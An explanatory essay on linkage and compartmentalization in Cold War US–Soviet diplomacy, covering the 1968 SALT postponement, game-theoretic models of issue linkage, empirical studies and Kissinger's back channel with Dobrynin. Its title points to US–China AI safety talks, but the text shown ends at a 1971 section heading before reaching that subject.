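# Linkage and Compartmentalization in Cold War Diplomacy, and What They Imply for US–China AI Safety Talks

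## What do linkage and compartmentalization mean?

In diplomacy, linkage means making progress on one issue depend on conduct on another. Compartmentalization, also called insulation, means keeping talks on one issue going regardless of what happens on others. Any two governments face this choice when they need each other's help against one danger but are in conflict over other issues. American and Soviet leaders faced it repeatedly between 1968 and 1987, and American officials debated it using roughly these terms.

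### The two blocs and their agenda

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that followed the Second World War. The United States led NATO, an alliance with Canada and most of Western Europe. The Soviet Union led the Warsaw Pact, an alliance of communist states in Eastern Europe. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in the number of intercontinental missiles it had, and either country could devastate the other.

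In *What History Can Teach*, the historian James Cameron (2020) attributes the superpowers' negotiations to worries they gradually discovered they shared. A common explanation is that both wanted a stable nuclear balance, in which neither could strike first and escape retaliation, but Cameron finds this insufficient because both kept improving their weapons while they talked. Both worried that West Germany would get its own nuclear weapons and that such weapons would spread more widely. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, thought that as many as seven other countries might soon acquire them, and a regional war between new nuclear states could have drawn in both superpowers. The two governments also worried about restless allies in both blocs. These shared worries persisted when the superpowers fell out over something else, which is the basic case for compartmentalization.

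Strategic arms, meaning long-range nuclear weapons and the defences against them, took up most of the negotiators' time. From 1981 the two sides also negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in and aimed at Europe. Soviet leaders wanted trade, credit and Western technology. Scientists and artists travelled under exchange agreements. American politicians pressed for human rights inside the Soviet Union, above all the right to emigrate. Each government also objected to the other's actions in regional wars, including those in Vietnam, the Middle East, Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan.

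| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1968 | The superpowers sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, against the spread of nuclear weapons, and announce that they will hold talks on strategic arms |
| August 1968 | Warsaw Pact forces invade Czechoslovakia; President Lyndon Johnson holds back the start of the talks |
| November 1969 | The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) open in Helsinki |
| May 1972 | President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sign the SALT I agreements |
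| January 1975 | President Gerald Ford signs the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which ties Soviet trade terms to emigration |
| 1979 | President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II; Soviet troops invade Afghanistan in December, and Carter shelves the treaty |
| 1981–82 | Talks open on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), then on strategic arms reductions (START) |
| 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down a South Korean airliner; Soviet negotiators later walk out of the INF talks as new American missiles reach Europe |
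| 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader; nuclear arms talks resume |
| December 1987 | President Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

Historians call the easing of tension from about 1969 to 1979 détente.

### What people mean by linkage

Nixon described the choice two weeks after taking office, in a letter of 4 February 1969 to his secretary of state, William Rogers. The letter appears in *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*, a volume of declassified papers from the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Nixon wrote that the Johnson administration had looked for issues on which both sides stood to gain, and had tried to "insulate" agreement on them from conflicts elsewhere. He accepted that this might be sound for cultural or scientific exchanges. But on what he called the crucial issues, he wanted Soviet leaders to understand that they could not benefit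 from cooperation in one area while exploiting tension in another.

The letter combines a forecast with a policy. The forecast is that real cooperation in one place cannot last long beside confrontation in another. The policy is to withhold cooperation until Soviet conduct improves. A reader can accept either without the other. If the forecast is right, attempts at compartmentalization will eventually fail, whatever a president decides. If it is wrong, linkage is a choice, and its advocates have to show that it is worth the cooperation it puts at risk. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, built a policy on linkage, and its results are still disputed.

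A government that compartmentalizes can protest, arm itself or impose penalties in one dispute and still send negotiators to a meeting about another. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who would serve on Kissinger's staff, wrote in a January 1969 briefing paper that Washington should "not be reluctant to compartmentalize our affairs with the USSR" where that suited American interests. In the same sentence, he warned against helping Soviet leaders win acceptance of their control over Eastern Europe.

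People use "linkage" to mean at least three different things, and much of the argument about whether it works comes from confusing them.

Bargaining linkage offers the other side a gain on one issue in exchange for a concession on another. A package offer, whose parts must all be accepted together, is a strict version of it. Nixon had bargaining linkage in mind when he told his National Security Council in January 1969 that strategic arms talks were "certainly the carrot" for getting Soviet help over Vietnam. It needs a counterpart who values the gain and can deliver the concession, and Soviet diplomats often denied that they could secure their allies' cooperation. The other side may also hear the offer as a threat. Yuri Tcherniakov, the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington that January, warned a Nixon aide that his government was highly sensitive to any hint that one subject was being used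 to "blackmail" it on another. Yet he expected his government to agree to start talks on missiles, Vietnam, Europe and the Middle East all at once, with each understood as part of a larger whole. He objected to making one set of talks a condition for another.

In punitive suspension, a government stops existing cooperation to punish the other side's conduct in an unrelated field. This is attractive largely because the government can do it overnight and without the other side's consent. But if the cooperation served both countries, the government that suspends it also loses its own benefits. And a penalty can deter only if the other side expects it before acting.

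Spillover is damage from one dispute that reaches another issue without any government deciding to link them. Voters may grow angry, for instance, or legislators may stop trusting a treaty partner. In one example, *Arms Control in the Cold War*, an overview from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, attributes criticism of SALT II more to a changed political climate than to the treaty's own faults. Spillover calls for a different remedy from the other two, because a president can withdraw an offer or lift a suspension but cannot order the Senate to feel differently about the Soviet Union. Leaders can also use spillover as an excuse, choosing to suspend talks and then saying that public opinion left them no choice.

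Congress and private citizens can use linkage, as presidents do. Congress made Soviet trade terms depend on emigration. In an extract from his memoirs that appears in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger complained that critics who had called linkage a relic of the Cold War then adopted it and "went us one better." Some American scientists refused to take part in Soviet exchanges because of how the Soviet state treated their colleagues.

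An adversary can also use linkage. The Office of the Historian's summary of the Johnson years describes Soviet leaders delaying strategic arms talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin told Johnson that he wanted those conflicts addressed first. Yet during the same years of frozen relations, Soviet leaders negotiated and signed the Outer Space Treaty because, in the view of the American ambassador in Moscow, they could not afford an arms race in space. Neither government held to one method, and each linked issues when it expected to gain from doing so.

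### August 1968

In June 1968, Kosygin finally agreed to strategic arms talks. On 19 August the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad for early October, and the next day Kosygin proposed that delegations begin the arms talks in Geneva on 30 September. The White House planned to announce the summit on 21 August. On the night of 20 August, Warsaw Pact forces invaded Czechoslovakia to end the reforms of its communist leader, Alexander Dubček.

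On about 18 August, two days before the troops moved, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had apparently approved the letter from Kosygin (1968) on a date for the talks. Its members seem to have expected, or at least hoped, that the invasion would not affect the talks, and they certainly took that line afterwards. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Notes of the 590th Meeting of the National Security Council* show that in early September Secretary of State Dean Rusk told colleagues that the Soviet government was "actively trying to put across the idea" that the invasion should not affect its relations with Washington.

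Johnson later wrote in his memoirs, which CAFE's *A Shattering Moment* quotes, that he had known anything drastic in Czechoslovakia would derail the talks, at least for a time. But the State Department's historians judge that he was "clearly unaware" of how grave the situation was. His defense secretary, Clark Clifford, had advised him in late July not to rush into a meeting.

Johnson called an emergency session on the night of the invasion. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Emergency Meeting of the National Security Council* show how few options the participants had. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the United States lacked the forces for any military response. Johnson asked, "Can we talk now after this," and whether attending the summit would look like condoning the invasion. The summit announcement was one of the few things he could withhold,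 and he told Rusk to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that it would not go ahead. Officials also cancelled goodwill events, including a Minnesota band's tour of the Soviet Union.

Within weeks Johnson was trying to undo the postponement. Notes of a September meeting in the files of the CIA (1968) record the remark that Czechoslovakia "does not necessarily block" talks on missile defences. That month Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, wrote down the president's terms for Dobrynin in a *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*. Johnson would still consider meeting in the first ten days of October if the chances of a good result were high, but Dobrynin should understand how angry Congress was. Soviet leaders were willing to meet, but Charles Bohlen, a senior State Department expert on the Soviet Union, objected that a summit would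 look like forgiveness and would weaken American efforts to strengthen NATO. Nixon won the presidential election in November and let Soviet leaders know that he "seriously objected" to a meeting before he took office. By 11 December the White House had become less interested in a summit.

The episode began as a suspension, although Johnson and his advisers talked more that night about appearances than about changing Soviet behaviour. During the autumn, the main obstacles were spillover in Congress and among the allies, and the American electoral calendar. From January 1969 it became bargaining linkage, because the new administration wanted progress on Vietnam and the Middle East before committing to talks.

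### Three tests

To judge this case and later ones, it helps to ask whether conduct on the other issue changed, whether the cooperation survived, and who was harmed.

Soviet conduct in Czechoslovakia did not change after the talks were postponed. Rostow had wanted Soviet leaders to set a date for withdrawing their troops as part of the preparation for a summit, but the occupation continued into the next administration. Johnson's ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, told the National Security Council that the Soviet leaders had invaded because they felt their power at home was under threat. Delayed arms talks mattered little by comparison. Washington had also done little to warn them of consequences beforehand. According to RFE/RL, Rusk had assured Dobrynin in July that the United States would stay out of Czechoslovak affairs. After the invasion, Dobrynin did pass on an assurance that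 rumours of a Soviet move into Romania were unfounded. But the postponed talks probably had little to do with this restraint, since Johnson had just issued a public warning on the subject and Thompson saw no threat to communist rule in Romania that would have prompted an attack. Showing that linkage changed conduct requires ruling out other explanations like these.

The cooperation survived, but SALT did not open in Helsinki until 17 November 1969, thirteen and a half months after the date Kosygin had proposed. Johnson was president for less than four of those months. For the rest, Nixon's officials were reviewing American policy and looking for progress on other issues. They did so against the advice of Thompson, who told Nixon in February that tying the start of talks to political concessions might have the opposite of the intended effect. Another record from the Office of the Historian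 shows that Thompson and Dobrynin were still discussing the prospective talks over dinner in early May. By then Sonnenfeldt had judged that the protest measures over Czechoslovakia had "probably outlived their purpose." The invasion therefore explains the missed opening in September 1968 but not the whole delay. A new president might well have paused the talks for a review even if Johnson had started them.

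Both countries kept arming during the year's delay. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, at about the time the talks opened the Soviet Union was rapidly adding land-based and submarine-launched missiles, while the United States had stopped adding launchers but was preparing to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile. SALT I left those multiple warheads unlimited, but an earlier start would probably not have produced a ban, because Nixon and Kissinger rejected one when others proposed it. Kissinger, defending his own treaty in an interview held by the National Security Archive, said that the decision to build small missiles with many warheads dated from McNamara's time and that the Soviet Union, so far as Washington knew, did not yet have even a design. No one has a firm figure for the delay's effect on the number of weapons. Johnson lost the negotiation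 he had pursued for two years, and the postponement did nothing for the Czechoslovaks, on whose account he had made it.

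## When does tying issues together help cooperation, and when does it hurt?

Johnson's failure in 1968 does not show that linkage usually fails. Starting in the late 1970s, political scientists and economists tried to work out when, in general, linkage helps cooperation and when it hurts. Some studied whether it helps governments reach an agreement, and others whether it helps them keep one. The answers can differ, because adding an issue may make a deal attractive enough to sign but also expose it to more outside crises.

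### Trading across issues

Tollison and Willett (1979) observed in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* that most well-publicized linkage proposals came from governments trying to extend their bargaining power on one issue to others. But linkage can also benefit both sides. Tollison and Willett used the economic theory of exchange to consider how governments could complete more deals by trading across issues.

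Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal on one issue would leave the United States 6 better off and the Soviet Union 2 worse off, while a deal on another issue would leave the United States 3 worse off and the Soviet Union 5 better off. Each side will refuse the deal that hurts it if that deal is offered alone, but the two deals together leave each side 3 better off. Cash could achieve the same result, but governments rarely pay each other directly for changes in policy.

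Adding issues can also ruin a deal. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, examined how adding or subtracting issues changes the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals both sides prefer to no deal. Suppose a two-part package is worth 3 to each side. If the United States adds a demand worth 4 to itself and −5 to the Soviet Union, the package becomes worth 7 to Washington and −2 to Moscow. Soviet leaders will refuse all of it, including the two parts they would have accepted together. Sebenius also warned of practical problems, such as unintended complexity and the need for more information. For instance, arms experts and trade officials usually work in different ministries, and each new subject brings in more people whose consent a negotiator needs.

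Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, distinguished mutual linkage from linkage that one side obtains by coercion or threat. After signing, a government that traded willingly has a reason to keep the bargain, whereas one that gave in to a threat may look for a way out.

Governments can also change which issues they treat as separate. In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) traced linkage to changes in governments' knowledge and objectives, which lead them to redefine the issues. For example, missile defences and offensive missiles look like two subjects until an official concludes that building defences prompts the other side to build more missiles. That official then has a technical reason to negotiate over both together, even if neither side wants leverage.

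### Why pooling threats can work

Even if both governments want to sign a package, each may later be tempted to break it, and no court can force a superpower to comply. Theorists usually represent this problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both cheated. If the game is played only once, both players cheat. If it is repeated indefinitely, each player can make future cooperation depend on what the other does now.

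The condition for cooperation depends on three quantities. Let c be each government's gain per period from cooperation, compared with having no agreement. Let t be the extra, one-time gain from cheating. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much governments value the future. At d = 0.8, a gain of 5 next year is worth 4 today, and the same gain in two years is worth 3.2.

A government that keeps cooperating receives c now, plus a future worth c·d + c·d² + c·d³ and so on, which adds up to c·d/(1 − d). A government that cheats receives c + t now and nothing afterwards. Since it receives c now in either case, cooperation holds when

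t ≤ c·d/(1 − d)

With d = 0.8, the right-hand side is four times c. The formula assumes that both governments face the same payoffs, that each detects cheating before the next period, and that neither knows of a final period after which good behaviour would no longer benefit it. It also assumes permanent punishment, meaning that cooperation never resumes after one breach.

Suppose two rivals have one agreement on arms and another on regional wars, with invented payoffs. Arms limits are worth 5 a period to each side, and cheating on them brings an extra 10. The future of the agreement is worth 5 × 4 = 20, so the limits hold, with 10 to spare. Restraint in regional wars is worth only 2 a period, and cheating, perhaps by arming a client for a quick victory, brings an extra 14. Future restraint is worth 2 × 4 = 8, less than the 14 from cheating, so that agreement fails.

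Now suppose both governments agree that cheating on either issue will end cooperation on both. A government that cheats will then cheat on both at once, because it will lose both agreements anyway. It gains 10 + 14 = 24 but gives up a future worth (5 + 2) × 4 = 28, so both agreements now hold. The spare 10 on arms covers the shortfall of 6 on regional restraint. Kissinger similarly hoped that Soviet leaders would value arms talks enough to show restraint elsewhere.

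McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, showed formally that players who link several repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas can sustain cooperation even in a game where cooperating would be irrational if the game were played alone. Bernheim and Whinston (1990) analysed the same mechanism among companies in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*. Companies that compete in several markets can threaten to answer a price cut in one with price cuts in all of them. "Cooperation" here means keeping prices high at customers' expense.

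Tying two identical issues together adds nothing. Two copies of the arms agreement would double the gain from cheating to 20 and the value of the future to 40, so the agreement would still hold. Two copies of the regional agreement would still fail, because the gain from cheating would be 28 and the value of the future only 16. According to Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, Bernheim and Whinston call this an "irrelevance result." Pooling helps only when one agreement has more enforcement than it needs and the other has too little. An agreement that offers little reward for cheating, such as a rule for avoiding collisions between warships, may hold without being tied to another issue.

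In the example, cooperation on the tied pair also takes more patience. Arms limits alone hold when d is at least about 0.67, but the pair needs about 0.77. If d is 0.7, perhaps because leaders are thinking mainly about the next election, the pair fails because its future is worth only 16.3 against a temptation of 24. Arms limits alone would have survived, at 11.7 against 10. Bernheim and Whinston's companies never do worse by having the option to pool, because they don't have to use it. Governments lose that choice once they commit to treating two issues as one.

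The formula shows when governments can cooperate, but they may still fail to. If each expects the other to cheat, both will. Caroburnett, Galiani and Torrens note in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Not Seem to Work When It Is Mostly Needed* that states often deal with each other repeatedly, yet lasting disarmed peace is rare.

### Outside crises

So far, only cheating can end cooperation. Suppose instead that in every period, each issue also has an independent 10% chance of an outside crisis, such as a coup or a border shooting, that permanently ends cooperation on it. Future gains now count only if the agreement survives, so for arms limits alone, the effective discount factor falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The multiplier d/(1 − d) falls from 4 to about 2.57, and the future of the agreement is worth about 12.9, which still exceeds the temptation of 10.

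The tied pair is more fragile because a crisis on either issue ends both agreements. The chance that both issues escape a crisis is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the risk is 19% per period. The pair's effective discount factor is 0.648 and its multiplier is about 1.84. The combined future is worth 12.9, far below the temptation of 24. By tying the issues, the two governments lose arms limits they could have kept.

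| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Value of the future, no outside crises | Value of the future, 10% risk on each issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms limits alone | 10 | 20 (holds) | 12.9 (holds) |
| Regional restraint alone | 14 | 8 (fails) | 5.1 (fails) |
| Both, tied | 24 | 28 (holds) | 12.9 (fails) |

It matters what exactly the governments tie together. They could punish deliberate cheating on both issues but let arms limits continue after a regional crisis that neither side caused. At a 10% risk of such a crisis, the linked agreements would still fail, because their future would be worth about 16.5, less than the 24 needed to deter cheating. At a 2% risk, their future is worth 24.8 if arms limits can survive a regional crisis and 23.2 if they cannot, so cooperation holds only if they can. When crises are rare, therefore, governments may be able to use linkage to deter cheating if they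 don't also let a crisis on one issue end cooperation on the other.

Doing this requires them to tell cheating from bad luck. Thomas studied companies that cannot see each other's prices. When a company's sales collapse, it does not know whether a rival has undercut it or demand has fallen. In one illustration, each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a bad shock, and any shock ends cooperation. If the companies treat the markets separately, cooperation survives in both with probability 9/16, in one with probability 6/16 and in neither with probability 1/16. If they tie the markets, cooperation still survives in both with probability 9/16, but the probability that it fails in both rises to 7/16, because a shock in either market now ends cooperation in both.

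Thomas considered these strategies too simple and looked for better ones. In one, companies respond mildly to a bad result in one market and severely to bad results in both. This can work better than treating the markets separately, but only if bad results are common enough. When they are rare, a company can cheat in one market, blame luck, and count on a good result in the other. If the companies have perfect information about one market and poor information about the other, tying the two may bring no benefit, and frequent shocks in the uncertain market can destabilize the other. Arms limits were similarly easier to verify than regional restraint. Officials could count missile silos by satellite, but they could argue for months about whether Soviet leaders had encouraged an ally's offensive.

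### Where the extra enforcement comes from

In the worked example, arms limits are all or nothing, which leaves some enforcement power unused. Real negotiators can often choose how deeply to cut. If they have already cut as far as the threat of retaliation will support, no enforcement power is left to support cooperation on another issue.

Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, examined linkage between trade and the environment. If two policies do not affect each other, like car tariffs and whaling rules, and governments can enforce cooperation more easily on one, linkage shifts enforcement from that one to the other. Governments might get stricter environmental standards but have to accept higher tariffs. This can still be worthwhile, but those the tariffs hurt have a reason to oppose it. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*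 describes a related trade-off among many countries, where linkage may bring more of them into cooperation on one issue but drive some out on another.

Limão found that linkage can strengthen cooperation on both issues when the policies reinforce each other, so that raising one increases the benefit of raising the other. In his trade model, this happens only if pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and import-competing industries don't have too much political power. Missiles and regional wars may not meet equivalent conditions.

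*Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo 2001) is more favourable to broad agreements. It models two countries facing several repeated dilemmas and finds that one "grand international agreement" is usually best. Linkage is especially useful when the issues are substitutes, because losing cooperation on both then hurts more than the two separate losses combined, and cheating on both brings less than the two separate gains combined. Separation can be better when cheating on both issues brings more than the separate gains combined. If governments can hand such issues to independent agencies that will not coordinate their cheating, they remove the temptation to cheat on both at once. Linkage may then do harm if it prevents this delegation and enforcement is about equally strong on both issues to begin with.

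### Credibility and ratification

Permanent punishment is the most demanding assumption in the example. Soviet leaders would have to believe that Washington would give up arms limits forever over a breach in a regional war, even though the United States would also lose 5 a period. The threat is credible in a narrow game-theoretic sense, because a government that expects the other side to cheat gains nothing by complying alone. But both governments would be better off restoring the arms limits after a breach, and if Soviet leaders expect that to happen, the threat no longer deters them from abandoning regional restraint. Johnson, after all, was trying to revive his summit within weeks of the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

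Shorter punishments can work if they last long enough. With d = 0.8 and no outside crises, arms limits alone hold if a breach suspends cooperation for four periods, while the tied pair needs a suspension of nine. If a period is a year, the longer suspension would have to outlast two full presidential terms, and each new president would have to keep carrying out a predecessor's threat.

Making the future more valuable can also delay agreement. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) separates choosing a deal from enforcing it. When governments care more about the future, a deal is easier to enforce, but each side has more reason to hold out for better terms because it will enjoy them for years. A large package may encourage the same hard bargaining, since more depends on its terms.

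Leaders also need support at home. In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann (1997) extended the repeated game to two levels, domestic and international, so that breaking a domestic promise can trigger a breakdown of international cooperation, and vice versa. If commitments are stronger at one level, that "credibility surplus" can support cooperation at the other. For example, a president who has promised Congress to stop arms talks after a regional breach would lose political support by ignoring the breach, so a foreign government has more reason to believe the threat. The same promise makes it harder to resume talks when both governments want them. Lohmann also found conditions under which governments do better by keeping domestic and international issues separate.

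Two agreements that could each be ratified alone may fail when combined. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. Suppose 25 senators oppose an arms treaty and 20 others oppose a trade treaty. The treaties would pass separately, with 75 and 80 votes, but a combined treaty would get only 55 and fail if every opponent of either part voted against it. Combining them can also win votes, because a senator who mildly dislikes the arms limits may accept them to get the trade provisions. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly the opponents feel and how much the two groups overlap.

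### Evidence from treaties and experiments

Linkage is hard to test because treaty records omit failed negotiations. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) combined data on military alliances with new data on failed alliance talks, collected from diplomatic histories. Trade and alliances suited the test because governments often negotiate them separately, so a trade offer in alliance talks is likely to be deliberate linkage. One such offer failed in 1816, when Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies but refused Britain's request to open the colonies to trade.

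The full dataset covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, each involving at least one European power. Of these, 181 produced an alliance. Poast matched negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not, and compared how often each group succeeded. Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. After he allowed for offers that historians might have failed to record, the largest possible effect was 23 points.

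In *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, Poast (2013) found the opposite for 1815 to 1859, when trade offers lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. He had expected them to help less in this period, because European governments widely accepted free-trade agreements only after Britain and France signed one in 1860. This fits Tollison and Willett's argument, since one side can trade a concession for another only if the other side wants it.

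The estimates rest on very few cases. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade. Poast urged great caution about the negative result. The positive result also calls for some caution, because governments may add trade to talks that are already going well, and matching can correct for this only where the data record the relevant differences.

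Poast also asked whether linkage helps agreements last. In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), he studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals and have trouble keeping allies because they are exposed to invasion. Those whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than other buffer states. Both tests concern governments that were seeking an alliance and offering each other gains. They support bargaining linkage under those conditions but don't show whether rivals can change each other's conduct by suspending existing cooperation.

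A laboratory experiment came closer to the worked example. In *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), each participant played two repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, either both with one partner or each with a different partner. According to the paper's online appendix, cooperation could hold in the easier game if the chance of another round was at least 0.11, and in the harder game if it was at least 0.52. When the same two people played both games, cooperation could hold in both if the chance was at least 0.38. With a 0.5 chance of another round, cooperation in the harder game was therefore theoretically possible only between people who played both games together.

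Playing both games with the same partner did not raise the overall rate of cooperation, but it did change how people played. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues reported in the working-paper version that participants often linked their choices across the two games. This helped pairs cooperate in both games but made them less likely to cooperate in only one. Two governments whose only working agreement is on arms therefore have a reason to hesitate before tying it to another issue.

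## Did Kissinger's linkage change Soviet conduct?

Kissinger began tying arms talks to other subjects before he took office. On 2 January 1969, at Nixon's transition headquarters, he met Boris Sedov, a Soviet intelligence officer whose official post was embassy counselor. When Sedov asked about strategic arms talks, Kissinger repeated what he had told Sedov in December, that political and strategic issues could not be completely separated. Sedov also asked whether a new Soviet plan for the Middle East would count as a sign of good faith, and Kissinger said he would have to study it.

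Sedov also hoped that Nixon's inaugural address would mention open lines of communication with Moscow. Kissinger replied that this would be easier if Soviet leaders were more cooperative over Vietnam. According to records from the Office of the Historian, Nixon then agreed to include the reference anyway, but to wait until 17 January before telling Sedov, in case Sedov brought something first. Kissinger had asked for Soviet cooperation in return for something Nixon was willing to give without it, and he later did the same when more was at stake.

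### From idea to policy

In his letter of 4 February to Rogers, which he also sent to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, Nixon applied linkage to strategic arms talks. He wanted their timing to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris peace talks on Vietnam, even if that delayed them beyond the end of the technical review. He also wanted to keep open publicly the possibility that there would be no talks. Otherwise, he feared, Soviet leaders would use arms talks as a "safety valve" while refusing to compromise on other issues. But he denied wanting "artificial linkages" between particular points, and he did not say how much progress would be enough.

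Kissinger set out the reasoning for Nixon two weeks later. Supporters of compartmentalization saw arms talks as a firebreak that could stop a confrontation from spreading to the whole relationship. Kissinger leaned toward the view that separating the talks from other disputes might encourage Soviet leaders to take more risks, because they could press for gains in one place while using the prospect of agreement in another to weaken American resistance.

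That week, officials gave the National Security Council a paper with three options. Nixon could refuse arms talks only after major aggression, as Johnson had. He could let arms talks and political talks advance in parallel, and sign agreements only if Soviet behaviour elsewhere was reasonably cooperative. Or he could insist on political settlements first. The paper's case against linkage included the prediction that Soviet leaders who favoured arms talks were unlikely to make political concessions just to get them started, because they thought the talks served both countries. The council never discussed the paper.

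When Nixon met Dobrynin on 17 February, he asked for less than his letter had implied. He said agreement on one issue need not wait until others were settled, although progress in one area was bound to influence the rest. His example, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, was that trouble in Berlin would make it harder to get the Senate to approve the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He was warning about spillover, not setting a condition. Malcolm Toon, the American diplomat who took notes, thought Soviet leaders were uneasy about what linkage really meant.

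Dobrynin had brought a note offering to discuss the Middle East, Vietnam, Europe, arms control and scientific cooperation. Kissinger was pleased and told Nixon, "In other words, we have the 'linkage.' Our problem is how to play it." But Soviet leaders had agreed only to discuss several subjects at once, as Tcherniakov had predicted. In a message before the meeting, Dobrynin had again objected to conditions.

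### The back channel

A government needs someone with authority over both Berlin and missiles to trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. In Washington, different officials handled Berlin, the Middle East and arms control. Nixon gave Kissinger that authority through a back channel to Dobrynin that bypassed the State Department. Dobrynin had asked for something similar, preferring to deal with someone Nixon trusted who was "not part of the diplomatic establishment." The two men held their first private meeting on 21 February 1969.

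The State Department was less interested in linkage and continued to conduct its own diplomacy. On 8 March Rogers raised with Dobrynin the possibility of four-party talks on Vietnam's political future. Kissinger thought Rogers had given away a bargaining position, and he talked of having to leave. On 1 April Rogers told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that Washington would deal with each subject separately and without conditions. The State Department's *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel* shows that in early May Thompson, acting under instructions, told Dobrynin that the United States hoped to discuss a date and place for SALT soon. Kissinger pointed out to Nixon that the president had not yet decided how to proceed. American diplomats were offering the Soviets talks without the conditions that Soviet leaders were hearing about from the White House.

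Kissinger tried to bring the State Department into line, with limited success. In January 1971, he sent Rogers new procedures. According to the department's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*, Rogers then had his officials told to keep clearing important cables with the White House only when he or one of two senior deputies thought it necessary. Kissinger relied increasingly on secrecy. In February 1972, before Dobrynin was to see Rogers, Kissinger told the ambassador what Rogers did and did not know. Rogers did not know, for example, about Nixon's proposal to limit missile-carrying submarines.

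This secrecy led to technical mistakes. The National Security Archive (2007), which published some of the Soviet records of the channel, notes that Dobrynin could consult experts in the Soviet foreign ministry, while Kissinger would not discuss the talks with State Department officials who might have helped him. Dobrynin noticed that Kissinger avoided details for fear of being "caught flat-footed." Kissinger initially agreed to leave submarine-launched missiles out of a proposed freeze, which later caused serious complications in SALT. The formal arms negotiators therefore had practical as well as institutional grounds to object, since they had to work with terms they had not helped to draft.

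The two sides' records also differ about what Kissinger said. In September 1970 he confronted Dobrynin about a Soviet submarine base under construction in Cuba. By his own account, he said that relations had reached a turning point and that Soviet leaders had to choose between conciliation and confrontation. Dobrynin's usually detailed report contains no such language. The National Security Archive suggests that Kissinger may have added the tough words to his account to satisfy Nixon. If so, Soviet leaders never received the threat and could not have responded to it.

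### Vietnam and the delayed opening of SALT

Kissinger wanted Soviet help on Vietnam and the Middle East before opening SALT, and the Middle East was the easier of the two. Soviet and American diplomats had met four times by the end of March, and Soviet officials accepted that Israel would not withdraw from occupied land before the parties agreed on a whole settlement. This was a real change from the Soviet position in 1967. But the Soviets had already shifted in this direction in a plan from December 1968, before Nixon took office, so his delay of SALT cannot have produced that shift.

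Kissinger made a more explicit offer on Vietnam in April. Cyrus Vance, until recently the deputy head of the American delegation in Paris, would go to Moscow to discuss strategic arms and meet secretly with a North Vietnamese negotiator. Kissinger's talking points called a Vietnam settlement "the key to everything." The terms included a cease-fire, mutual withdrawal of troops and a peaceful political role for the communist-led National Liberation Front in South Vietnam. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he never received a reply from Moscow.

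His own files suggest he did receive an answer of a kind. In *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin June 11 1969*, Kissinger (1969) reported that Dobrynin assured him the Soviet government had passed on "our discussion of April," probably meaning this proposal, to North Vietnam's leaders in Hanoi with a recommendation. Dobrynin said those leaders believed they knew their own needs better. Kissinger pointed out that the Soviet Union supplied 85% of their military equipment. Dobrynin asked whether he wanted Soviet leaders to issue an ultimatum, and Kissinger declined to tell them how to treat an ally.

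Soviet leaders had reasons not to issue one. An American intelligence estimate of February 1969 predicted that they would want the Vietnam negotiations to succeed, but not if it damaged their future relations with Hanoi. The Soviet Union and China were competing for influence among communist governments. Dobrynin told an American senator in March that if the United States resumed bombing, his government would have to give North Vietnam more aid or lose credibility with other socialist countries. SALT would have had to matter more to Soviet leaders than this credibility, and they expected the United States to want SALT anyway.

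They were right. By the June meeting, the United States had already offered to start SALT, although the war continued. Kissinger then moved the condition to other benefits, telling Dobrynin that more trade, a summit and a "really massive change" in relations depended on a Vietnam settlement. Dobrynin complained that the Americans always seemed to link things. Soviet leaders no longer faced a condition on SALT but took until October to agree on a date, so they caused part of the delay.

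Nixon also tried threats. In October 1969 he and Kissinger ordered a secret, low-level alert of American forces, including nuclear ones, hoping to pressure Soviet leaders into helping with Vietnam. The Soviet government never mentioned the alert. That month Nixon told Dobrynin that the United States might do "something dramatic" for relations if the Soviet Union did something in Vietnam. SALT opened in November without a settlement in either Vietnam or the Middle East.

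### Berlin and SALT in 1971

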